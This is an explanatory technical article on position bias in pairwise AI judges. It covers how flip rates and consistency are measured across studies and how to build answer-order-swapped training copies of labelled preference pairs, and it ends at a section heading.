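# Training pairwise AI judges on both answer orders: position-swap data augmentation and its effect on consistency

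## Pairwise judges and why answer order changes their verdicts

A pairwise judge is a language model that reads a prompt and two answers to it and outputs which answer is better. Developers use such judges because human comparison is slow and expensive, and because many of the tasks people give language models (summarise this article, explain this proof) have no answer key. The judge's input is a sequence, so one answer has to come first. On a sizeable share of pairs, the judge prefers a different answer when the order is swapped, so at least one of its two verdicts is wrong. Swap augmentation tries to correct this by training the judge on every pair in both orders.

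### Preference pairs, judges and reward models

Pairwise judges are trained on labelled preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label for which answer is better. A human annotator usually provides the label, but sometimes a stronger model does, or a program if the question has a checkable answer.

A judge's verdicts are mostly used for ranking and training. In ranking, many models answer the same prompts, the judge compares the answers, and the wins add up to a leaderboard. In training, the judge's choice between two answers becomes a preference label or a reward for the model that wrote them. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) point out in *Opening LLM Judges* that in all these uses people treat one small output as the judge's decision. If the order of the answers changed that output, the error passes directly into the ranking or the trained model.

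A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, so no answer order exists. The scalar reward model works this way: a network takes a prompt and one answer *a* and returns a single number, r(a). To train it on preference pairs, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose r(a) = 1.2 and r(b) = 0.4. Then *a* beats *b* with probability sigmoid(0.8), about 0.69, and *b* beats *a* with probability sigmoid(−0.8), about 0.31. These probabilities sum to one whichever answer comes first in the data file. Training minimises −log of the labelled winner's probability. If *a* is the labelled winner, this loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. A swapped copy of the pair has the same winner and loser, so it produces the same loss and gradient, and adding it only counts the pair twice.

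A pairwise judge's verdict can depend on answer order because the network processes both answers together. People still use pairwise judges because direct comparison seems to work better than scoring. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) chose the pairwise setting in *Judging the Judges* partly because earlier work had found that it agreed more closely with humans than scoring did.

Developers turn a general language model into a judge in two main ways. Supervised fine-tuning uses example inputs paired with target outputs, and adjusts the model's weights to make those outputs more probable. For a judge, the input is the prompt with both answers, and the output is the label, sometimes preceded by written reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own output, a rule assigns it a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more probable. A judge trained this way might write out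 its reasoning, give a verdict, and receive a reward when the verdict matches the label.

### How often the verdict changes

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour the answer in a particular slot, first or second, whatever its content. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a judge compares two answers to the sum 1 + … + 100. One answer gives just "5050", and the other also shows the formula. When the answer with the formula is second, the judge picks it for its computational detail. When the order is swapped, the judge picks the shorter answer, which is now second, for being more concise. Each explanation sounds fine on its own, so a single run would not reveal the bias.

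Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, measured the flip rate, the share of pairs on which a judge picks a different summary when the order is swapped. They had four language models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian, and kept the summaries to about a tenth of the article's length because judges tend to favour longer answers. Four judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders, with no option to call a tie. The researchers ran all the comparisons twice, once with the article before the summaries and once with it after. The flip rate ranged from 24% to 53%.

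| Judge | Flip rate, article first | Same slot twice: first / second | Flip rate, summaries first | Same slot twice: first / second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.2% | 52.3 / 1.0 | 32.7% | 7.2 / 25.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 10.7 / 17.3 | 45.9% | 10.2 / 35.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.1% | 15.4 / 11.7 | 48.6% | 8.4 / 40.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25.2% | 19.3 / 5.9 | 23.7% | 11.3 / 12.3 |

A judge that chose at random would flip on half the pairs. But these pairs are about as hard to judge as any (same article, same length, similar wording), and the judges are cheap or older models, much weaker than the strongest systems of late 2026. Shi and colleagues found that judges become more consistent as the quality gap between two answers widens, so easier pairs should give lower flip rates.

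Some of the flipping is also noise. Zarei and colleagues repeated identical calls on 50 of the articles, with the summaries first. GPT-OSS-120b changed 14.9% of its verdicts, GPT-5-mini 12.8% and GPT-4o-mini 1.6%. A judge with no position bias would still flip about as often when the answers are swapped as it does on identical calls. Noise therefore accounts for a good part of GPT-OSS-120b's 23.7% flip rate but almost none of GPT-4o-mini's 45.9%. GPT-OSS-120b's flips in the summaries-first layout also split almost evenly between the slots, as they would if they were noise.

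In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) removed sampling noise by running four small open models deterministically. Repeating the same order changed none of 100 verdicts, but swapping the order changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. Flip rates ran from 31.5% to 50.4% on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult pairs with a known right answer, and from 17% to 38% on 1,802 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations. On JudgeBench, the verdict from the original order was right on 60–69% of the pairs that did not flip and on 47–51% of those that did. When a verdict flips, it is right in exactly one of the two orders, so anyone who runs a single order gets the right verdict on about half of those pairs and cannot tell which pairs they are.

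The twelve commercial judges that Shi and colleagues tested in 2024 were inconsistent on 18–43% of their MT-Bench pairs. The two sets of figures come from models and set-ups too different to show a trend, but they give no reason to think the problem has gone away.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, disagrees and calls position bias negligible, at most 0.04 in five judges on a scale where 1 means always picking the first slot. Soumik suggests better instruction tuning as the reason. However, each test pair held two identical answers and the judge could declare a tie, which is an easy call when the texts match word for word. The tie option alone does not explain the low figure, because when Zarei and colleagues offered one on their similar but distinct summaries, the judges still chose the same slot in both orders on 13–70% of pairs. Soumik's result therefore shows that those five judges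 can recognise a duplicate, but it has little bearing on close calls between different answers, where a judge is needed.

### Which slot wins

The slot a judge favours varies from model to model. In the article-first layout above, with identical prompts and summaries, almost all of DeepSeek-V3.1's flips favoured the first slot, while GPT-4o-mini's leaned towards the second. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) found a slight lean towards the second slot in a DeepSeek and a Qwen judge, and a strong lean towards the first in Nemotron.

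A single judge can also change which slot it favours. DeepSeek-V3.1 switched from the first slot to the second when the article moved below the summaries. The slot next to the article did better in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, but this pattern does not hold elsewhere. In *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), the source text came before the two summaries, and all three judges favoured the second slot, the one further from the source. The test used 1,000 pairs from SummEval, a collection of human-rated news summaries. Claude-Haiku-4.5 chose the second slot in both orders on 794 pairs and the first slot in both orders on one. The corresponding counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), however, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. That sample is small, but it is enough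 to make it unsafe to assume that GPT-4o-mini will prefer the second answer under a new prompt.

Zhang and colleagues also fit a model that puts a size on the bias. It extends Bradley-Terry with a position term. Leaving ties aside, the log-odds that the judge names answer A over answer B are

- 2θ + 2β when A comes first,
- 2θ − 2β when A comes second.

2θ is the content margin, the part of the score difference that follows the answers when they swap places. 2β is the position offset, the part that stays with the slot. The more likely verdict names the same answer in both orders only if θ is larger than β in absolute value. The fitted β was about −2.35 for Claude-Haiku-4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a negative value means the judge favours the second slot. To outweigh the slot, content must favour one answer by odds of more than about 110 to 1 for Claude-Haiku-4.5,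 but only about 3 to 1 for GPT-4o-mini.

### Where the order dependence comes from

There are three usual suspects: causal attention, position encoding, and habits that the model learned from its data. The evidence for them is uneven.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use attention to pass information between tokens (words or pieces of words). Causal attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so information from the first answer reaches the second answer's tokens, but not the reverse. Position encoding gives the model each token's place in the sequence. The most common kind, rotary encoding, rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to their position, which makes the attention between two tokens depend on the distance between them.

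Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, argue that causal attention and position encoding are the only two operations in a transformer that make order matter, since every other operation gives the same result wherever a piece of text stands. They support this with a construction in which the two answers attend to each other in both directions and their positions are assigned by a computed importance score instead of by prompt order. The output then provably does not depend on which answer came first. This strongly supports the claim that causal attention and position encoding make order dependence possible, but it does not show which slot a judge will favor, or by how much.

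Theory on the direction of the bias is less settled. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that in a deep enough stack of causal attention layers, each token's context traces back almost entirely to the first token of the sequence. Early tokens influence later ones both directly and through every token in between, and this advantage compounds with each layer. Rotary position encoding works against this by favouring nearby text. The proof covers attention alone, without the residual connections that carry a token's own representation past each layer. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, include those connections and find that the collapse onto the first token is no longer inevitable. At realistic depths, they get broad profiles of influence, often U-shaped, in which both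 ends of the input outweigh the middle. They still describe the architectural origins of the bias as poorly understood.

These results don't show which answer a judge will favor, because the first is nearer the start of the prompt and the second is usually nearer the verdict. The theorems also concern how much influence a stretch of text has, which doesn't determine whether the judge approves of it. A judge that draws more heavily on one answer could just as well notice more of its faults.

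The remaining explanation is that judges learn the bias in training. A model that saw many comparisons with the better answer in the same slot could have learned to treat the slot as a clue. The evidence for this is indirect. Judges built on the same causal design lean in opposite directions on identical prompts, which suggests that the learned weights matter as well as the architecture. In Mukherjee and Sitaram's work on 41 open judges, switching off a small set of attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, cut the position-bias gap by 33–54%, against about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Switching off heads selected on one benchmark cut the gap by 51% on others. So part of the bias is in particular learned components, but these results don't show what caused it. Wu and colleagues study the role of data in controlled numerical experiments, though not in judges. The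 direct test would be to change the balance of answer orders in a judge's training data and see whether its bias changes.

### Swapped copies and two-order judging

Swap augmentation makes exactly that change. It adds to the training data a copy of each labelled pair with the answers exchanged and the label changed to match. Take the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" with one right and one wrong answer:

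| | First answer | Second answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Canberra | Sydney | first is better |
| Swapped copy | Sydney | Canberra | second is better |

When the training set contains each pair in both orders, a judge that always picks the first answer gets one order right and the other wrong. Position no longer predicts the label, so the judge can only lower its training loss below chance level by using the content of the answers. Swapping the order doesn't change the model's causal attention or position encoding, so the trained judge still computes something different for each order and has to learn weights that bring both computations to the same verdict.

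People often confuse swap augmentation, which trains a judge on both answer orders, with two-order judging, which runs a finished judge on both orders and combines the two verdicts. The names also overlap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses "swap augmentation" for judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts disagree, a procedure that Soumik calls "Position Swap". Two-order judging leaves the model's weights and position offset unchanged, and every comparison takes two calls. Training on both orders doubles the training set once and produces a different model, which can then judge each pair in a single call if its remaining bias is small enough.

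## How to measure whether a judge depends on order

To test whether a judge depends on order, testers run it on each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and compare the verdicts. If the judge must name a winner, each pair has four possible outcomes: the judge is right both times, wrong both times, picks the first slot both times, or picks the second slot both times. Picking the same slot twice is a flip, because the judge has chosen a different answer each time. The standard measures are all calculated from the counts of these four outcomes.

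### Formulas for a judge that must pick a winner

Call the four counts R (right in both orders), W (wrong in both), S1 (first slot twice) and S2 (second slot twice), out of N pairs. Then:

- consistency rate = (R + W) / N
- flip rate = (S1 + S2) / N
- position-consistent accuracy = R / N
- bias toward the first slot = S1 / N
- bias toward the second slot = S2 / N
- delta bias = |S1 − S2| / N
- average single-order accuracy = (2R + S1 + S2) / 2N

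The last formula counts one right verdict for each flip.

The four counts add up to N, so without ties the consistency rate and the two slot biases always sum to 100%. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) reports 85.82% consistency for GPT-4 as a judge, with 6.10% bias toward the first slot and 8.10% toward the second, which sum to 100.02% because of rounding. If a paper's three figures sum to well under 100%, the paper put some pairs in another category. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), for example, has a separate column for errors.

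Only the split between R and W needs labels. Unlabelled pairs are enough to measure flips and slot biases, but these measures don't indicate whether the judge is right.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge compares 100 labelled pairs in both orders, with these results:

| Outcome | Pairs | Right verdicts per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 60 | 2 |
| Wrong in both orders | 12 | 0 |
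| First slot twice | 20 | 1 |
| Second slot twice | 8 | 1 |

The judge got 120 + 20 + 8 = 148 of its 200 verdicts right, so its average single-order accuracy is 74%. It named the same answer in both orders on 60 + 12 = 72 pairs, for a consistency rate of 72% and a flip rate of 28%. Position-consistent accuracy is 60%, and delta bias is 20 − 8 = 12 points.

The 74% is an average over the two orders, and a single run could give a higher or lower score. The judge would score 60 + 20 = 80% if the right answer always came first in the test file, and 60 + 8 = 68% if it always came second. The gap between these two scores is the delta bias. The benchmark RewardBench lists the preferred answer first in every pair, so Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, randomised the order of each pair before testing their judges.

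### What each number hides

The table below adds five invented judges to the worked example. The first four rows all have the same average accuracy.

| Judge | R / W / S1 / S2 | Average accuracy | Consistency rate | Position-consistent accuracy | Delta bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 60 / 12 / 20 / 8 | 74% | 72% | 60% | 12 |
| Flips evenly in both directions | 60 / 12 / 14 / 14 | 74% | 72% | 60% | 0 |
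| Never flips | 74 / 26 / 0 / 0 | 74% | 100% | 74% | 0 |
| Never wrong in both orders | 48 / 0 / 32 / 20 | 74% | 48% | 48% | 12 |
| Tosses a coin (on average) | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Always picks the first slot | 0 / 0 / 100 / 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100 |

Accuracy measured in only one order is almost no guide to how often a judge changes its verdict when the answers are swapped. Even a judge with 74% accuracy averaged over both orders could flip on none of its pairs or on as many as 52%.

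A high consistency rate doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In the worked example, 12 of the 72 consistent verdicts are wrong, and a judge that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports a real case in which models compared events by their order in time. Phi-3-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 85.5% of comparisons but agreed with the human labels on only 60.2%. Llama-3-8B was less consistent, at 79.9%, but agreed with the human labels more often, at 73.1%. When Liu and colleagues reworded the prompts, consistency and human agreement mostly rose and fell together, so consistency is a useful clue to accuracy but can't replace labels.

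Delta bias measures how lopsided the flips are, so it can be zero for a judge that flips often. In the summaries-first layout described earlier, GPT-OSS-120b flipped on 23.7% of pairs but had a delta bias of only about one point. Any measure based on how often the judge picks each slot has the same limitation. Norman and colleagues define position bias as |P(A wins) − 0.5|, where P(A wins) is the first-shown answer's share of wins over both orders. The judge in the worked example picks the first slot in 72 + 40 = 112 of its 200 verdicts, or 56%, so its position bias is 0.06. Without ties, this figure is always half the delta bias.

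Position-consistent accuracy is the strictest of these measures because it counts a pair only if the judge decides it correctly in both orders. It doesn't distinguish consistent errors from flips. A judge that scores 60% might be wrong in both orders on the other 40% of pairs, or it might flip on all of them. Swap augmentation is meant to reduce flips, so measuring whether it worked also requires the flip rate.

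*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) raises the more basic objection that flip rates give every pair equal weight. On close pairs, even a good judge chooses almost at random, and its flips average out over many comparisons. Flips on lopsided pairs do more damage to a ranking, but they make up a small part of the flip rate. This is a good reason to report flips separately for close and lopsided pairs. However, only random flips average out. A judge that leans towards the first slot on close pairs will keep favouring whichever model's answers come first, unless the test balances the orders.

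A judge's flip rate also depends heavily on the test set. In Norman and colleagues' tests of 16 judges, the median flip rate was about 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench.

### What changes when the judge can call a tie

With a tie option, each order has three possible verdicts, which makes nine combinations per pair. Zarei and colleagues sort them into four groups:

- consistent winner: the judge names the same answer in both orders;
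- strict reversal: the judge picks the same slot in both orders;
- tie disagreement: the judge calls a tie in one order and names a winner in the other;
- stable abstention: the judge calls a tie in both orders.

A stable abstention counts as consistent, because the verdict didn't change. Strict reversals and tie disagreements together make up what Zarei and colleagues call total order disagreement. Their results for GPT-5-mini, with the article placed before the summaries, show how much depends on which of these one counts:

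| Outcome | No tie option | Tie option |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent winner | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| Strict reversal | 27.1% | 12.8% |
| Tie disagreement | – | 26.4% |
| Stable abstention | – | 12.6% |

The tie option cut the judge's strict reversals by more than half but raised its total order disagreement from 27.1% to 39.2%. Across the study's eight combinations of judge and layout, strict reversals fell in seven and total disagreement rose in six. A tie disagreement is milder than a reversal, since the judge never contradicts itself about which answer is better. But the order still decided whether an answer got a win, so both figures are worth reporting.

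Ties also give a judge an easy way to look consistent. A judge that called every pair a tie would have a consistency rate of 100% and be useless. For this reason, Zarei and colleagues also report winner coverage, the share of pairs with a consistent winner, and a tie-adjusted bias:

tie-adjusted bias = strict reversals / (strict reversals + consistent winners)

This is the flip rate among pairs where the judge named a winner both times. For GPT-5-mini in the table, it is 12.8 / 61.0, or about 21%, a modest improvement on 27.1%.

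GPT-4o-mini's results show why these extra figures matter. In one set-up, Zarei and colleagues had it compare summaries on four separate criteria, with the summaries placed before the article. Total disagreement fell from 82.2% to 36.4% when the model was allowed to call ties and had to write an analysis of each summary before judging. Yet it picked the same winner in both orders on only 8.9% of comparisons and switched winners on 9.3%. When it named a winner in both orders, it therefore contradicted itself about half the time, as often as random choice would.

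Giving a judge the option to call a tie can change its other verdicts, even if it hardly ever uses that option. When the prompt allowed ties, DeepSeek-V3.1 called a tie on only one of 1,200 article-first pairs, but its total disagreement rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. Flip rates from prompts with and without a tie option are therefore not directly comparable.

Zhu and colleagues instead assign a direction to each disagreement that involves a tie. If an answer wins in one slot and only ties in the other, the pair counts as bias toward the slot where it won. Consistency and the two slot biases still sum to 100% under this rule, but the slot biases now include both full reversals and changes between a win and a tie.

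In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) also combine the two. They asked eight frontier models to compare copies of an answer that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Their swap error counts every case where swapping the copies changes which one wins, including when a tie becomes a win. It averaged 31.4% across the judges, and the lowest was 24.4%. The paper's abstract says the most stable models reverse about a quarter of their decisions, but the formula also counts tie disagreements, so some of those cases aren't reversals. There may be many such cases, since the judges were told to choose a tie when uncertain.

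The chance level moves too, as *mimeo* (2026) points out. Suppose a judge ignores the answers and picks the first slot with probability p, the second with probability q, and a tie with probability t. It will be consistent with probability

2pq + t².

A judge that guesses at random, with no slot preference, picks the same answer in both orders 50% of the time if ties aren't allowed. If ties are allowed and all three verdicts are equally likely, its verdicts are consistent 33% of the time. If it calls ties 80% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the two answers, consistency rises to 66%.

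Ties also complicate Norman and colleagues' measure of position bias. If ties stay in the total, a judge that declares a tie 10% of the time and splits its other verdicts evenly will pick the first slot 45% of the time. Its measured position bias is then 0.05, although it favors neither slot. This may have affected their figures. Llama 3.3 70B has a flip rate of 0.077 on MT-Bench and a position bias of 0.057, but without ties the position bias can't be more than half the flip rate. Either ties entered the calculation or the two test runs differed in some other way.

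### One word, several measures

Papers often use a different name for the same measure, or the same name for different ones. The commutativity score of Liu and colleagues is an example of the first. They take a set of n items, ask the model to compare every pair in both orders, and compute

s_comm = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × (number of pairs with the same verdict in both orders).

A set of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so this is the consistency rate for that set. Liu and colleagues average the scores over all sets. In their results table, they describe the score as "measured in accuracy", which is misleading because the formula doesn't use correct labels.

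Papers define "position bias" differently. *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) defines it as one minus the consistency rate, which is the flip rate. By that definition, a judge that tosses a coin has a position bias of 50%, although it favours neither slot. The paper's judges also graded how strongly they preferred an answer, but a change from a strong to a weak preference for the same answer still counted as consistent. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) instead uses the average absolute or squared difference between the judgments from the two orders, so a change in strength adds to the measured bias.

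*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines "intra-pair instability" as the share of pairs whose verdict changes in any way between the two orders, including changes to or from a tie. The table applies these definitions to the judge in the worked example, which never calls a tie.

| Source | Name of the measure | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | position bias | 0.06 |
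| Zhu and colleagues | delta bias | 0.12 |
| Zhao and colleagues | position bias | 0.28 |
| Feng and colleagues | intra-pair instability | 0.28 |
| Liu and colleagues | commutativity | 0.72 |

"Flip rate" is also ambiguous. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), it refers to verdicts that change when the judge sees the same pair again in the same order. Claude-Haiku-4.5 had a flip rate of 2.9% in this sense, despite its strong preference for the second slot in the SummEval test described earlier. The tasks were different, but a low flip rate of this kind doesn't rule out order dependence, because a judge that always picked the second slot would score 0%. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares the two orders but also counts a pair as a flip if either output is invalid, so a judge that makes formatting errors can appear to depend on order.

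Even with an agreed definition, the choice of denominator can change how judges compare. Zhang and colleagues report the pairs on which each judge picked the second slot in both orders as a percentage of "biased samples", which exclude ties and consistent verdicts. On this basis, GPT-4o-mini and Claude-Haiku-4.5 look similar, at 83% and 87%. As shares of all 1,000 pairs, the same counts are 27% and 79%. Zhang and colleagues also print the raw counts, so readers can calculate either percentage.

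## How to build the swapped copy of a labelled pair

Making a swapped copy means exchanging the two answers and updating everything else in the record that refers to an answer by its position, while leaving the rest unchanged. Scores and labels can be converted with simple rules, but written explanations often can't. Swapping also doesn't correct a label that was already wrong.

### One record, field by field

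The record below comes from JudgeLM, the judge that Zhu and colleagues trained on GPT-4's judgments. The explanation is shortened, and the reference answer, label and graded label were added for illustration.

| Field | Original | Swapped copy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Create an acronym using the letters ABCDEF | unchanged |
| Reference answer | All Bears Can Dance Every Friday | unchanged |
| Text under "Assistant 1" | FIDE | A Better Comprehension of Digital Education Fund |
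| Text under "Assistant 2" | A Better Comprehension of Digital Education Fund | FIDE |
| Scores | 2 10 | 10 2 |
| Label | 2 | 1 |
| Graded label | 2 much better | 1 much better |
| Explanation | Assistant 1 uses only the letters FIDE. Assistant 2 uses them all. | Assistant 2 uses only the letters FIDE. Assistant 1 uses them all. |

The headings "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2" stay in place, and only the answers beneath them are swapped. If the headings moved with the answers, the label wouldn't need to change, but the judge could still learn to favour a name. Suppose 60% of the labels in a dataset are "Assistant 1". Adding the swapped copies brings that down to 50% if the headings stay fixed, but leaves it at 60% if they move. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* tests for a preference for a name by renaming the assistants in the prompt.

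**Labels and scores.** If the dataset calls the slots A and B, a verdict of A becomes B, a verdict of B becomes A, and a tie stays a tie. Ai and colleagues use this mapping to check a judge's verdicts in testing, and it works equally well for training labels. In JudgeLM, the higher score wins and equal scores are a tie, so swapping the scores also swaps the verdict. If a dataset stores the scores and the verdict separately, both need to be swapped.

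**Graded labels** keep their strength and reverse their direction when the answers are swapped. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same", "B slightly better" and "B much better". If a file stores these as 1 to 5, the new code is 6 minus the old one. If it stores them as −2 to 2, the sign changes. A probability p that the first answer is better becomes 1 − p. A program that only exchanges the letters A and B leaves all three numeric forms unchanged.

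The prompt and reference answer stay the same in the swapped copy, but a reference that is itself one of the two competing answers changes position like any other answer. This happens in JudgeLM, where Zhu and colleagues added the references to the pool from which they drew answer pairs. GPT-4 scored most JudgeLM records differently when it saw a reference, so they generated separate judgments with and without one. During training, they randomly replaced some records with the version that has no reference. A developer who does this should make the random choice once per pair, because otherwise the two copies can end up with verdicts from different judgments.

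**Length limits.** *PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained a judge on labels from GPT-3.5 and cut all inputs to 1,024 tokens. Cutting the end off a long record removes part of one answer from the original and part of the other from the swapped copy, so the label may fit neither. Shortening each answer before building the two records avoids this, as does dropping records that are too long.

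Two quick checks catch most mistakes in these fields. Swapping a record twice should return the original exactly, and the finished dataset should have the same number of labels for each slot.

Some judges also train on single answers, which have no order to swap. In *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained their judge, Auto-J, on 3,436 pairs and 960 single answers. Swapping doubled the number of pairs, so they duplicated the single-answer records too, to keep the ratio between the two the same.

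Some developers keep only one version of each record. The training command released by Zhu and colleagues sets the option swap_aug_ratio to 0.5, which suggests that their program swaps half of the records instead of adding a swapped copy of each. The rules for converting a record are the same either way.

### Explanations that refer to the answers

Zhu and colleagues swapped the answer numbers in GPT-4's explanations along with the scores. Li and colleagues did the same with "Response 1" and "Response 2" in Auto-J's training data.

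JudgeLM's illustration of a swapped record contains a mistake. FIDE is now Assistant 2's answer, and the explanation correctly begins by calling Assistant 2 unhelpful. But the next sentence still names Assistant 1 as the one that used only the letters FIDE, where the number should have changed to 2. The sentence after that correctly gives Assistant 2 the score of 2. Someone may have edited the illustration by hand, so it doesn't prove that the training data has the same mistake, but it shows how easy it is to miss a reference when swapping.

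A JudgeLM model trained with swapping made a similar mistake in a sample output for a flower-categorising task. It correctly gave the better answer 8 and the worse one 2 in both orders. In one order, though, its explanation calls Assistant 1 more helpful, then credits Assistant 2 and gives it the 8. One example isn't enough to show that faulty copies caused this.

How much such errors matter depends on whether the explanation comes before or after the verdict. JudgeLM writes its scores first, so a wrong number in the explanation can't change them. Auto-J and the judge in *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) explain first and then decide. Their verdicts build on the explanation, so a number left unswapped can train the judge to praise one answer and choose the other.

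Replacing names fails in several ways:

| Original explanation | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The first response has the wrong date." | Exchanges only "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2" | No change, so the sentence now blames the other answer |
| "Both are correct, but the former is shorter." | Exchanges only "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2" | No change, so the sentence now praises the other answer |
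| "Answer 1 cites no source." | Exchanges only "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2" | No change, because the teacher used a different name |
| "Assistant 1 correctly picks option 2." | Exchanges every 1 and 2 | "Assistant 2 correctly picks option 1", which misreports the answer |

"The former" still refers to the right answer after the names are swapped if both names come before it in the text. For example, "Assistant 1 and Assistant 2 are both correct, but the former is shorter" remains true. The program that swaps the names needs to make both replacements at once or use a temporary placeholder. If it first changes every "Assistant 1" to "Assistant 2", and then every "Assistant 2" to "Assistant 1", only Assistant 1 is left in the text.

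Even a perfect replacement leaves the explanation discussing the answers in their old order. In the acronym record, GPT-4 discussed the first answer first, so the swapped explanation starts with the second. The explanation is still accurate, and the order is probably harmless for a judge that gives its scores before explaining. But a judge that explains first has to learn two styles of reasoning, one of which the teacher never used.

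There are three main remedies.

A language model can rewrite the explanation for the new order, fixing phrases such as "the former". This takes one model call per record, and the model may alter the argument. It takes less compute to tell the teacher to use only fixed names for the answers, then search for words such as "first" and "latter" and drop the explanations that contain them. Similarly, Li and colleagues used rules to convert GPT-4's output to a standard format and discarded whatever the rules couldn't convert.

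The teacher can judge the swapped pair again and write a new explanation. This explanation will refer to the answers in their new order, but the teacher's verdict may not match the label. On JudgeLM's validation set, GPT-4 changed its verdict in some way on about 14% of pairs after a swap, and the new explanations for those pairs would support a verdict other than the label. A developer could give the teacher the label and ask it to justify that, but the teacher would then defend the label even if it were wrong.

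**Training on the verdict alone.** Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, trained a judge to output only "Output (a)" or "Output (b)". To make a swapped copy, they only had to exchange the answers and change the letter. But such a judge can't reason in writing before it decides, and it gives no reasons for people to check.

Training on the verdict alone is the safest choice if nobody needs the explanations. If people need them, regenerating them makes most sense when the teacher will label every pair in both orders anyway, because it will then write an explanation for each order.

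### Splitting the data before swapping

Developers hold back some labelled data to check a judge during and after training. Both copies of a pair have to go on the same side of that split. Otherwise the judge trains on one copy and is tested on the other, which has the same prompt and the same two answers. A judge that has memorised that the FIDE answer loses will then get the held-out copy right without comparing the answers.

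This is easy to get wrong, because some training software splits the data automatically. According to ms-swift's *Command Line Parameters*, versions of that fine-tuning toolkit before 3.6 set aside 1% of the training data for validation by default if the user hadn't supplied a validation set. If a developer doubles the data first and the software then draws 1% of the records at random, about 99% of the validation records will have their swapped counterpart in the training set. The validation score will look too good and may keep improving while the judge is only memorising pairs.

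The remedy is to split the data before swapping. Splitting by prompt is better still, since one prompt often appears in several pairs, and a judge that has learned the right answer to a question can use it on a new pair. Zhu and colleagues divided JudgeLM's data this way, with 100,000 questions for training and 5,000 for validation. Swapped copies are also useful for testing. Park and colleagues doubled their test sets by swapping, so their benchmark of 80 hand-checked pairs became 160 comparisons.

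### Labels from a teacher with position bias

When the labels come from a teacher model, they carry its position bias. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three language models labelled pairs in random order. All three favoured the second response, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. Instructions don't reliably prevent this bias. JudgeLM used a prompt instructing GPT-4 not to let the order affect its judgment, but GPT-4 still changed the 14% of verdicts mentioned above.

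Suppose the judge from the 100-pair example (60 pairs right in both orders, 12 wrong in both, and 28 flips, 20 of them toward the first slot) now serves as the teacher. It labels each pair once, in random order, with the right answer first half the time. On average, the labels come out like this:

| Training data | Labels for the first slot | Of these, right | Labels for the second slot | Of these, right |
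|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-order labels | 56 | 40 (71%) | 44 | 34 (77%) |
| With swapped copies added | 100 | 74 (74%) | 100 | 74 (74%) |

Before swapping, the teacher's bias shows in the data as too many labels for the first slot, and those labels are less reliable. Adding the swapped copies removes both signs but corrects no labels, so 26% remain wrong. This still improves training because the student can no longer learn the teacher's bias toward the first slot. But anyone who wants to measure that bias has to do so before adding the copies.

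About 14 of the 26 wrong labels come from pairs where the teacher's verdict changes with the answer order. The random order decided those labels, so the errors are noise that follows no pattern in the answers. The other 12 come from pairs that the teacher gets wrong in both orders, perhaps because of a bias toward longer answers. A student can learn a pattern like that, and swapping does not prevent it.

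The answer order must be random during labelling. Suppose a developer always puts model X's answer before model Y's, and the teacher's preference for the first slot gives X 20 wins and Y 8, regardless of answer quality. Each swapped copy keeps the same winner, so the finished dataset favours X in both orders. The teacher's position bias has then become a preference for X's style of answer, which further swapping can't remove.

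A student model can also have a position bias that it didn't get from its teacher. GPT-4 slightly favored the answer in the second slot on JudgeLM's validation set, but a small JudgeLM model trained on GPT-4's labels without swapping clearly favored the first.

### Keeping only the labels that survive a swap

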